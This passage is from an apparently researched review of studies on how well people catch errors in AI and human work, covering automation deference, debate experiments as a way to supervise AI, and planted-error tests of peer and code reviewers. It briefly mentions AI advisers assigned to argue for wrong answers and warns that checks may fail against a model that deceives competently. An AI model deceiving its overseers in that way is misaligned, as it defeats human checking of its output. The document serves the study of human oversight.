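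The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned $0.20 and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other group got neither. Everyone in this experiment also did one puzzle without the AI assistant, for comparison.

| | First experiment | Third experiment, no incentives | Third experiment, incentives and feedback |
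|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 45.8% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 71.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 31.5% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Rejected a wrong AI answer after asking | 20.2% | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Rejected a right AI answer after asking | 7.3% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The last row applies the d′ formula to the two rows above it, treating each rejection as a flag. These are group figures, and participants chose when to ask, so d′ is only a rough guide. But incentives and feedback made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, and general suspicion of the AI could not explain both changes. The 0.9 rise in d′ is larger than the 0.8 gap between reviewers A and B in the earlier example. If some applicants take a test seriously and others do not, it could therefore rank them mostly by effort.

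It is less clear that people became better at checking the AI. Incentives and feedback raised accuracy by 22 percentage points when people worked without AI, but by only 15 when the AI gave a wrong answer. Much of the improvement may have come from people solving the puzzles themselves. Even with incentives, they scored 19 points lower with a faulty assistant than without AI. Shaw and Nave combined the payments with feedback, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two helped. People may simply have learned from the feedback that this assistant was often wrong.

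In the second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who asked the assistant at least twice, accuracy on puzzles the assistant got wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the time limit.

Shaw and Nave call accepting AI answers with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In an interview with Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasted it with using a calculator, where the person hands over the arithmetic but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected its answer and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. About a quarter of the rejections therefore ended in a wrong answer, although they would count as catches in a simple tally of flags.

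Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people say they don't know, an option evaluators often have. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which the AI model almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In a later experiment, the advice appeared unasked, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

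People with access to the advice were also more confident and less accurate. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered no reward for accuracy in their second design, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with access to the advice, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones raised accuracy with AI to 17%, but people without AI reached 33% under the same payments.

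These experiments show how strongly a plausible answer discourages people from admitting ignorance. But ignoring the AI was the best strategy on nearly every question, so the results cannot separate skill at spotting errors from general distrust of AI.

### Traits linked to resisting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave also measured three traits. They tested fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a two-minute test of 13 questions. They used questionnaires to measure trust in AI and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. The table gives the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on each trait. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome is more likely at higher scores.

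| Trait | Odds ratio for a correct answer when the AI was wrong, first experiment | Resulting accuracy for someone who starts at 31.5% | Odds ratio for following a wrong AI answer rather than correcting it, all experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 1.96 | 47% | 0.37 |
| Need for cognition | 1.86 | 46% | 0.46 |
| Trust in AI | 0.36 | 14% | 4.36 |

These differences are large, but they don't directly measure skill at catching errors, because people with higher fluid intelligence can solve more of the puzzles themselves. Someone who already knows that the ball costs five cents doesn't need to find the flaw in the AI's explanation. An evaluator reviewing a long proof or a large change to a program usually can't work out the whole answer first. The link to intelligence may be weaker in such work, or domain expertise may matter more.

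Trust seems to affect readiness to flag more than sensitivity. In the second experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its advice overall, while fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not significantly predict following it. But that analysis combined right and wrong advice, so it could miss an effect of intelligence on sensitivity, because a person who accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones will not follow advice unusually often or rarely. An employer who screened for low trust might get people who reject more advice, both right and wrong.

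The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have led them to report more trust in it. Applicants for a reviewing job could also easily guess which answers an employer wanted.

Avoiding the AI can also look like skill at catching its errors. In the third experiment, among participants without incentives, those who asked the assistant once or never solved 41.9% of the puzzles it would have got wrong, compared with 26.8% for those who asked more often. They did better partly because they rarely saw a wrong answer. On puzzles the assistant would have got right, they scored only 47.6%, compared with 77.2% for those who used it more. A screening test should make everyone read the AI output, or people who never check any will score well.

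In *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, Flores Cruz (2026) came closer to the job by asking people to find inconsistencies in AI-written explanatory passages. In exploratory analyses, reading comprehension and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) predicted detection. Whether readers were told that a human or an AI had written the passage had no significant effect on catch rate, sensitivity or readiness to flag. This is mildly encouraging for test designers because it suggests that the label on a passage matters less than the passage itself, at least when readers know they are looking for inconsistencies.

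A second experiment in the dissertation varied how fast the words appeared. Readers who saw 100 words a minute caught more inconsistencies than those who saw 600, but they were also more willing to flag text, and sensitivity did not differ between the two speeds. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved detection, but a safer conclusion is that it made readers flag more.

Other evidence on traits is weaker. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first guessed alone and then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When the researchers had asked the model beforehand, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before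 the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have averaged 75% if they had copied the model's original answers.

Final accuracy correlated with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and a test of logical deduction (0.15). It did not correlate significantly with scores on a second version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, although the original version uses the kind of puzzle on which Shaw and Nave found large differences. Numeracy was no longer a significant predictor in fuller statistical models.

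However, a score based on only four questions is very noisy. If people's true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15, the score's reliability would be only about 0.33, and a true correlation of 0.44 between accuracy and numeracy would appear as 0.25. The results are therefore consistent with a moderate link, but they do not justify hiring by numeracy.

Recchia and colleagues also read the conversations in which participants answered correctly despite the model's original wrong answer, and these show how easily a score can overstate skill. The model's original answer was wrong for one question per participant, or 192 in all, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In four, the participant seemed to have meant to choose the other answer, and in six, the participant had learned nothing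 useful. One participant had consulted an outside source, against the rules, and another already knew the answer.

In the remaining 40 cases, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its responses, or did both. That is about 21% of the wrong answers, rather than the 38% implied by the raw score. The skill may not work on newer systems. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is wrong but consistent, or that deceives competently.

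### Judges with perfect records

The most striking individual records come from an early experiment on debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems that know more than the person checking them. Two debaters defend different answers and point out flaws in each other's case, and a less informed judge decides who is right. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly student debaters and members of the research team, to act as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote.

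Michael and colleagues reported that judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between humans. With a single human adviser, who had a 50% chance of being told to defend the wrong answer, judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions. Advisers who defended the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. Judges varied in skill, and the top two were right in all the human debates they judged, 36 in total.

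If every judge had an 84% chance of being right in every debate, the chance that two judges named in advance would get all 36 right would be 0.84³⁶, or about 1 in 530. But the researchers chose these two because they had done best. Nineteen people form 171 pairs, so if each pair had judged 36 debates, the probability that luck alone would produce such a pair would be at most 171/530, or about 32%.

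There were only 154 debates, so most pairs cannot have judged that many, and luck is a less likely explanation than the 32% figure implies. If the two judges had 18 debates each, at most eight judges could have had that many. If all eight were equally skilled, the chance that at least two would have perfect records is about 4%, though the true figure depends on how the debates were divided. The two judges' record is better evidence of skill than the one physician's perfect score, but it would be much stronger if the same judges had then done well in a new set of debates.

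Michael and colleagues add that every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This is hard to interpret because the number who would reach 90% by luck depends on how many debates each judge had. If equally skilled judges each had ten debates, about half would reach 90% by luck, but with eight debates only about a quarter would, because they would need a perfect score.

A judge's record also depends on the debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence. A judge who happened to get better debaters would look more skilled. Judges themselves had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong decisions and had ended the debate after one round in 25% (these categories overlap). Some people may be consistently more attentive or patient than others, and those habits would be useful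 in other kinds of review.

The judges chose between two answers while an opponent pointed out the flaws, so the task tested their ability to weigh criticism more than their ability to find errors unaided. The study also used GPT-4 as an adviser, and judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, and this result is now mostly of historical interest.

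*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with far more judges, but its results can't be used to identify which of them are skilled. The experiment collected judgments from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 debating both sides. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

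Each person judged only one debate, but measuring lasting differences in skill between people requires at least two. If 57.6% of people answer correctly, everyone may have had a 57.6% chance of being right, or 57.6% of people may always be right and the rest always wrong. Both cases would produce the same scores, and recruiting more people would not help to distinguish them. Carro and colleagues had good reason to use only one debate per person, since they wanted to prevent one debate from influencing judgments of the next.

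Confidence helped identify which judgments to trust. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of judgments made after a debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. The confident judges may have been more skilled, or they may have had easier questions. An employer could use confidence to decide which reviews need a second look, but this result does not justify hiring the most confident applicants.

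### How a visible AI answer hides differences

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each, far more than in the first, on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated which of two answers was right, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

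Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who checked several claims in a wrong explanation might find that most were true and become surer of the conclusion. The effect appeared even in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

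Half the participants also received a list of AI-written research questions to help them check the answer. The questions did not help overall, and in the first wave participants who received them did slightly worse, with 72% correct compared with 74%. Experts who rated the questions thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The total scores provide little sign that some participants were better than others. Mean accuracy was 74% without the list and 73% with it, and the standard deviations between people were only 4 and 6 percentage points. If everyone had a 74% chance on every question, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, and it would produce less if some questions were much easier than others. For example, if people were right 90% of the time when the AI was right and 26% of the time when it was wrong, which also gives 74%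 overall, the standard deviation from luck would be about 5 points.

A separate group of ten people answered the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of those people. Luck would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points, which leaves about 10 points for real differences between people and suggests a reliability of roughly 0.7. This estimate is very rough because the group had only ten people and the researchers did not assign them at random, but the spread is too wide to be explained by luck alone.

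People whose scores differ considerably when they research a question alone may score almost the same once they have seen an AI's answer. One likely reason is that they defer to the AI. Anyone who always copied it would have scored exactly 75%, whatever their ability.

Total scores can also hide differences in how people use the AI. Suppose one person accepts all 48 answers and another rejects six of the 12 wrong answers and six of the 36 right ones. Both score 75%, but the first has a catch rate of zero. The second has a catch rate of 50%, a false alarm rate of 17% and a d′ of about 1.0. Showing that the 106 participants were equally skilled would require separate results for right and wrong AI answers.

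The top two researchers in the group without AI might have had a method that others could copy. Recchia and colleagues tried to teach it to GPT-4o by training the model on records of the two researchers' work. The trained model did no better than the original GPT-4o did when asked the questions directly. This result is little evidence about whether people could learn the method, but it shows that training the model on those records was not enough to reproduce the researchers' results.

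### The missing retest

The main gap in the experimental evidence is that no published study appears to have given the same people two different sets of faulty AI output weeks apart. Without such a study, nobody can say how much of a person's success at rejecting wrong answers would last until the next month, even if faulty AI has a large effect on average.

*Interacting with fallible AI* describes two sessions in which the same people sorted the same images, first alone and then with mock AI advice that was sometimes wrong. The first session measures how good each person is at the task itself, so that ability can be separated from their response to bad advice. But only the second session contained AI errors, so the study cannot show whether people who resisted them once would do so again.

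*Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* repeated a general advice-taking test in which people had to learn when to trust advice whose reliability changed. Retest reliability was 0.61 for accuracy and below 0.5 for how often people took the advice. If measures of skill at checking AI output are similarly unreliable, a single session would be a poor basis for choosing individuals. The comparison is loose because the test didn't involve examining plausible but flawed work.

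Questionnaires are easier to repeat. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gave a 13-item scale twice to 92 people, one week apart, and twice to 122 people, two weeks apart. Repeating the scale can show whether people describe their habits consistently, but someone could consistently describe themselves as a careful checker and still miss most errors.

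The data from Recchia and colleagues' second study could provide a first estimate of how consistently people differ in catching AI errors, without a new experiment. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions in random order over several weeks, and the AI was wrong on about 12 of them. An analyst could correlate each person's catch rate on the earlier wrong answers with their catch rate on the later ones, and do the same for false alarms. With about six wrong answers in each half, an average catch rate of one third and a standard deviation of 0.15 in people's true catch rates, the expected correlation for catch rates is about 0.4. It would be zero if people did not differ, and 106 participants are enough to distinguish the two. Repeating the analysis with d′ would show whether any lasting difference was in skill or only in readiness to reject what the AI wrote.

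## Planted-error studies of peer reviewers and code reviewers

Medical journals and software researchers were planting errors to test reviewers long before AI systems wrote papers or code. Most of the participants were professionals doing familiar work on realistic documents, and the medical reviewers had more errors to find than people in the AI experiments usually did. However, people made the planted errors, which can differ from an AI system's own mistakes. These studies are therefore better evidence of how much reviewers differ from one another than of how many AI errors they would catch.

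### Nine major errors in a medical paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, tested about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They took three published reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report. The trials covered topics, such as medical records, that reviewers from any specialty could follow. Reviewers knew that the papers belonged to a study and were not paid.

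Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a trial, another received a self-teaching package by post, and a control group got no training. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that. Two researchers counted the planted errors each reviewer reported, without knowing the reviewer's group, and their counts agreed closely.

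On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The table gives the averages after training.

| Major errors found, out of nine | Self-teaching package | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

Trained reviewers at first caught about one more error per paper than untrained reviewers. By the third paper, this advantage had shrunk to 0.5 to 0.7 errors and was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for first-paper scores and multiple comparisons. They called the effect slight, and a review by Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

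Some of the gain may have come from greater readiness to criticise. After training, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 76% of the control group. All three papers deserved rejection, so the trial could not measure false alarms on sound papers. Reviewers got credit only for planted errors they named, but a reviewer who listed 20 complaints had a better chance of naming one than a reviewer who listed five.

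The papers also seem to have differed in difficulty. The control group, which had no training, averaged about 2.6 on the first paper, 2.13 on the second and 2.71 on the third. An employer who gives different test papers to different applicants would need to adjust the scores for difficulty, perhaps with a Rasch model.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, reports that reviewers spotted biased randomisation most often. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper identified this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the study's context.

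### Skill, knowledge or effort

The trial also shows that reviewers differed by more than luck. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, gives the standard deviation of the number of major errors found as 1.9 for the first paper and 1.8 for the third. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each error, the first figure would have been only about 1.4. KR-21, the shortcut formula for reliability, gives:

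KR-21 = 9/8 × [1 − 9 × 0.287 × 0.713 ÷ 1.9²] ≈ 0.55

The result for the third paper is about 0.42. A reliability of 0.55 implies that reviewers' true catch rates had a standard deviation of about 0.16, close to the 0.15 assumed in the earlier invented examples. The errors clearly differed in difficulty, so the real reliability is probably somewhat higher.

If a journal used the first paper as a screening test and kept the top tenth of its reviewers, those reviewers would have found about 5.9 of the nine errors on the test. On another paper of the same difficulty, they would find about 4.4, or 49%, provided that the measured differences between reviewers last. That is far better than the average of 29%, but they would still miss about half of the major errors. To reach a reliability of 0.8, the test would need about 30 errors, or three or four papers of this kind.

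However, reviewers read the first paper unpaid and in their own time, so the scores reflect effort as well as ability. A reviewer who spent three hours on the paper would have had a better chance of finding all nine errors than an equally able one who spent 40 minutes. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. Others searched for the paper, found the published original, and either assumed that the work must be good or realised that someone had altered their copy and looked harder.

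The dropouts also suggest that effort mattered. Reviewers who stopped after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who went on to review more. It seems more likely that the dropouts had little time and rushed their first review than that they were less able and found the work discouraging.

An employer may not care why a reviewer catches more errors, as long as the reason persists. Someone who is careful when unpaid will probably be careful at work too. But payment could make hurried reviewers slow down, which might change the ranking of reviewers. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, incentives and feedback together improved accuracy.

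The same reviewers read papers months apart, so this trial includes the kind of retest that the experiments with AI answers lack. Schroter and colleagues used the first-paper scores to adjust their comparisons, but their 2004 report does not give the correlation between a reviewer's scores on different papers. If all the measured differences between reviewers were lasting, the correlation between the first and third papers would be about 0.5. A much lower correlation would mean that the differences came largely from how much time people had that week, or from knowledge that helped with one paper and not another. At least 418 people reviewed each paper, so the existing data are enough to tell these possibilities apart.

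### Vulnerabilities in code

Code review is closer than peer review to checking AI output, since AI systems now write so much code. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in other people's browsers, cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send requests the user never intended, and SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to the database through an ordinary input field.

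None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. A developer with a 90% chance of catching each one would find all seven about half the time, if the catches were independent, so the group probably included very few developers that good. A developer with a 50% chance would find all seven only once in 128 attempts, so the result is compatible with a wide range of ordinary skill.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some, like reviewer A in the earlier example, may have been more willing to flag anything suspicious. Others may have spent longer on the application and written more reports of both kinds.

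Reviewers can miss a vulnerability because they don't know about it or because they aren't looking for it. *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) describes an online experiment designed to separate these causes. The researchers analysed reviews by 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java for a program that manages employees' holidays, without knowing the study was about security.

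The code contained one of two vulnerabilities, assigned at random, and both came from failing to check user input. One was a typical SQL injection. The other let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days, so the program would pay them instead of charging them. After the first review, the researchers told reviewers that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

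| | SQL injection | Negative number of days |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Nearly half of the people who had missed the SQL injection found it after the warning, so they probably knew how to recognize it but had been looking for something else. Several said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the negative holiday vulnerability, and 45 of the 52 people who had missed it still did not find it. Reviewers have to think of that attack themselves, whereas many textbooks cover SQL injection.

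The study only imperfectly separates not knowing from not looking. No group reviewed the code a second time without a warning, so some participants may have benefited only from reading it again. Others may not have tried hard the second time. When participants explained why they missed the negative number, they mentioned a lack of attention ten times and mistaking an ordinary bug for the vulnerability eight times.

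A screening test that tells applicants to look for a security flaw mostly measures whether they can recognise one. A test with no hint is closer to the job, where reviewers have to think of security, logic and missing cases without a prompt. Adding a second round with a hint, as Braz and colleagues did, would help an employer decide whether a weak reviewer needs more knowledge or a better routine.

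Braz and colleagues planted the ordinary bug to check whether participants were taking the task seriously, and 76 of them found it. Finding the bug was not significantly linked to finding the vulnerability, but one error of each kind is far too few to show whether there is a general skill at catching errors in code. Even if a single skill were behind both, and true catch rates had a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected correlation would be only about 0.09, and a study of 146 people would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

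### Reviewing what AI wrote

Developers sometimes accept AI-written code without reading it, though this seems to have become less common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, over half of the accepted changes written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. However, for 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes.

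Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse under different but reasonable ways of counting, and that another study found reviewers becoming less careful over time. Records of who approved a change also don't show how many bugs the reviewer missed, and measuring that requires code with known errors.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, judged whether assertions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. Developers can use assertions to check a program without reading all of it, but a wrong assertion will reject correct results. Each programmer was given ten short functions, each with one assertion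 to judge.

They accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and recognised 49.0% of the incorrect ones. If each rejection counts as a flag, their catch rate was 49% and their false alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. The unpaid puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had a similar d′, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

One function returned the items that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion looked reasonable but kept repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returned [1], but the assertion would require [1, 1]. Of the programmers who saw this assertion, 10% recognised it as wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

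For another function, which matches parentheses, 82% of programmers rejected the incorrect assertion, but only 18% accepted the correct one. Programmers therefore rejected the two versions about equally often, and including an item like this in a screening test would only favor people who are more suspicious.

Programmers' confidence did not predict whether they were right. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or incorrect, and whether they had judged it rightly or wrongly. By contrast, in the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, the most confident judgments were more often correct. An employer who wants to use confidence to decide which reviews need a second look should therefore first check that it predicts accuracy in that kind of work.

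People took longer to spot an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds). Explanatory comments did not help overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required were worse than exact ones, and people who read these incomplete comments were more confident than people who read no comment.

Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while they judged five assertions each. When they thought an assertion was wrong, they usually worked through an example that would break it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Used this way, examples don't catch errors that never raise a suspicion. The programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgments, and those 12 included seven of the 11 wrong judgments. Five of the functions that the assertions described came from a set chosen partly for its difficulty, so the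 proportions would differ in ordinary work.

The experiment used old models, short functions and a mix in which half of the assertions were wrong. Reviewers of current AI output usually see longer changes with fewer errors, and both differences would probably make the errors harder to catch. The result is still useful because the models made the mistakes themselves.

A label saying that AI wrote the code may change how long people look at it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. Humans had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. The practitioners looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they did not read more thoroughly. The files contained planted faults,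 but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unknown whether the extra time led to more catches. In Flores Cruz's experiment with written passages, a similar label had no significant effect on detection.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) measured repair rather than detection. In it, 917 programming students at the University of Auckland received AI-written code with deliberate bugs. They were warned that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and they could run tests that showed when the code failed. The students therefore knew that something was wrong and had to fix it, so the study didn't test whether they would notice an error on their own, which is the difficult step when errors are subtle.

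Pădurean and colleagues' method for making bugs could be more useful to an employer than their results. When the AI model wrote a correct program, they asked the same model for up to five versions with a realistic bug, and gave the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. A tester could make many items this way, hide the programs' test results from applicants, and include some of the correct programs to measure false alarms. The bugs would match the style of the surrounding code. The tester would still need to check how hard the bugs are to spot, because a bug that makes a program fail a test may also be obvious to a reader.

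AI reviewers can also influence what a human reviewer notices. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written code reviews. They found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. A list of small complaints may draw attention away from code that the AI review did not flag.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that will test the skill more directly. Developers will review changes written by AI agents, and the researchers will count the defects found and the false positives. Some developers will see only the code, while others will also see the prompt, a short rationale or the full record of the agent's session. If each developer reviews enough changes, the data could also show whether some developers are consistently better than others.

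### What job title and years of experience predict

Seniority predicts very little about the quality of peer reviews, though employers often use it to choose reviewers because it is easy to read from a CV. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 reviewers for a journal of emergency medicine and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank, formal training in critical appraisal and having led a funded research project did not predict higher ratings.

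A few background characteristics weakly predicted whether a reviewer would write an acceptable review. Reviewers at university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of writing one, and experience of reviewing grant applications had a similar association. Reviewers who had finished their training within the past ten years did somewhat better than those who had finished earlier, before adjustment for other factors. Even a statistical model combining all the background information had an area under the curve of only 0.52 for distinguishing acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones. Given one review of each kind, it would pick the acceptable one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

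The measure of quality may partly explain this result. Editors rated whole reviews, and a helpful review does more than list errors. Proctor, Dada and colleagues (2023) point out in *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* that editors agree only modestly about the quality of reviews, and noisy ratings hide real relationships. But Callaham and Tercier got the same result when they averaged each reviewer's ratings, which should have removed some of the noise. The journal had also stopped using reviewers who regularly did badly, so the remaining group was more uniform than a pool of applicants would be.

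Callaham and Tercier summarise four older studies with broadly similar results. In one, the reviewers with the highest academic status were the most likely to write poor reviews. In another, at the BMJ, younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics wrote better reviews, but these traits explained only 2% of the variation in quality. Younger reviewers may have more time or motivation, but none of this work establishes why they did better.

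Studies of software reviewers found much the same. In the experiment with 30 hired developers, more experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of AI tools predicted accuracy. Their null result is weaker than it sounds, because each person judged only about ten assertions. If true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15, a true correlation of 0.3 with experience would appear as about 0.2, and a study of 86 people would fail to detect it about half the time.

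Braz and colleagues found that how often people reviewed code, and whether they habitually considered vulnerabilities while coding, significantly predicted who would find the vulnerability in the first review. Years of professional development and years of Java experience did not. Recent practice may therefore matter more than accumulated years. But the model tested more than 20 characteristics, and at the usual threshold about one would look significant by chance. Among people who missed the vulnerability the first time, frequent reviewers were no more likely than others to find it after the warning.

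Specific knowledge was more clearly linked to success. Among the people who received the SQL injection, those who knew about vulnerabilities, had taken security courses or kept up with security news were more likely to find it. Years on the job are a poor substitute for this knowledge, since a developer can work for a decade without learning how an attacker thinks. All of these studies recruited people who could already do the basic work. Seniority was a poor guide to who was best within that group, but the studies give no reason to think that someone who cannot read Python could review it.

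Inexperienced reviewers can do better than the usual process when they have a checklist. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 early-career researchers, only 16% of whom had any training in peer review, used an online checklist to assess reports of randomised trials. They caught 84% of the inadequately reported points, compared with 19% for the journals' usual peer review. They also wrongly faulted more of the adequate points (37%, compared with 20%), but their d′ was still about 1.3, while that of the usual process was close to zero. The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers, who were writing ordinary reports and had no reason to comment on every point. The study also tested for missing details, which are easier to define than flaws in reasoning.

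Callaham and Tercier concluded that journals cannot choose good reviewers by their training and experience, and recommended that journals rate every review instead. An employer could similarly score each evaluator of AI output on items with known errors and on correct items, and give those scores more weight than the evaluator's job title.

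## Tests that measure detection as a stable ability

Psychologists have built tests for skills that resemble error-catching, such as telling AI-generated faces from photographs. They have also checked whether people keep their rank when they retake a test, which the experiments with faulty AI answers did not do.

### The AI Face Test

In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) designed the AI Face Test to compare people with one another. Each item shows two faces side by side for 1.5 seconds, one from a photograph and the other from StyleGAN, an early image generator. The participant picks the real one. Since every pair contains one face of each kind, a general tendency to suspect that faces are fake doesn't raise a person's score.

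The researchers used pilot results to choose pairs that people who did well on the rest of the test were more likely to get right, and aimed for a range of difficulty. They dropped most images with obvious defects because these were too easy or did not help to rank people. They deliberately chose the old generator because newer ones fool almost everyone, and scores based on guessing cannot be used to rank people.

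In the first study, 250 American adults took a version with 75 pairs, and its reliability within one sitting was 0.80. A week later, 100 of them took it again, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.70. That correlation may overstate how stable the skill is, because they saw the same pairs both times. They never learned the right answers, but some may have remembered a face and repeated their earlier choice. In the second study, another 250 people took a version with 60 pairs.

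Participants also took tests of object recognition, in which they memorised or matched unfamiliar computer-made shapes that differed only in detail. The first study compared this ability with face recognition, and the second compared it with general intelligence, which the researchers measured with vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and paper-folding puzzles.

| Measure | Correlation with AI Face Test, first study | Second study |
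|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Face recognition | 0.20 | – |
| General intelligence | – | 0.08 |
| Experience with AI | −0.03 | – |

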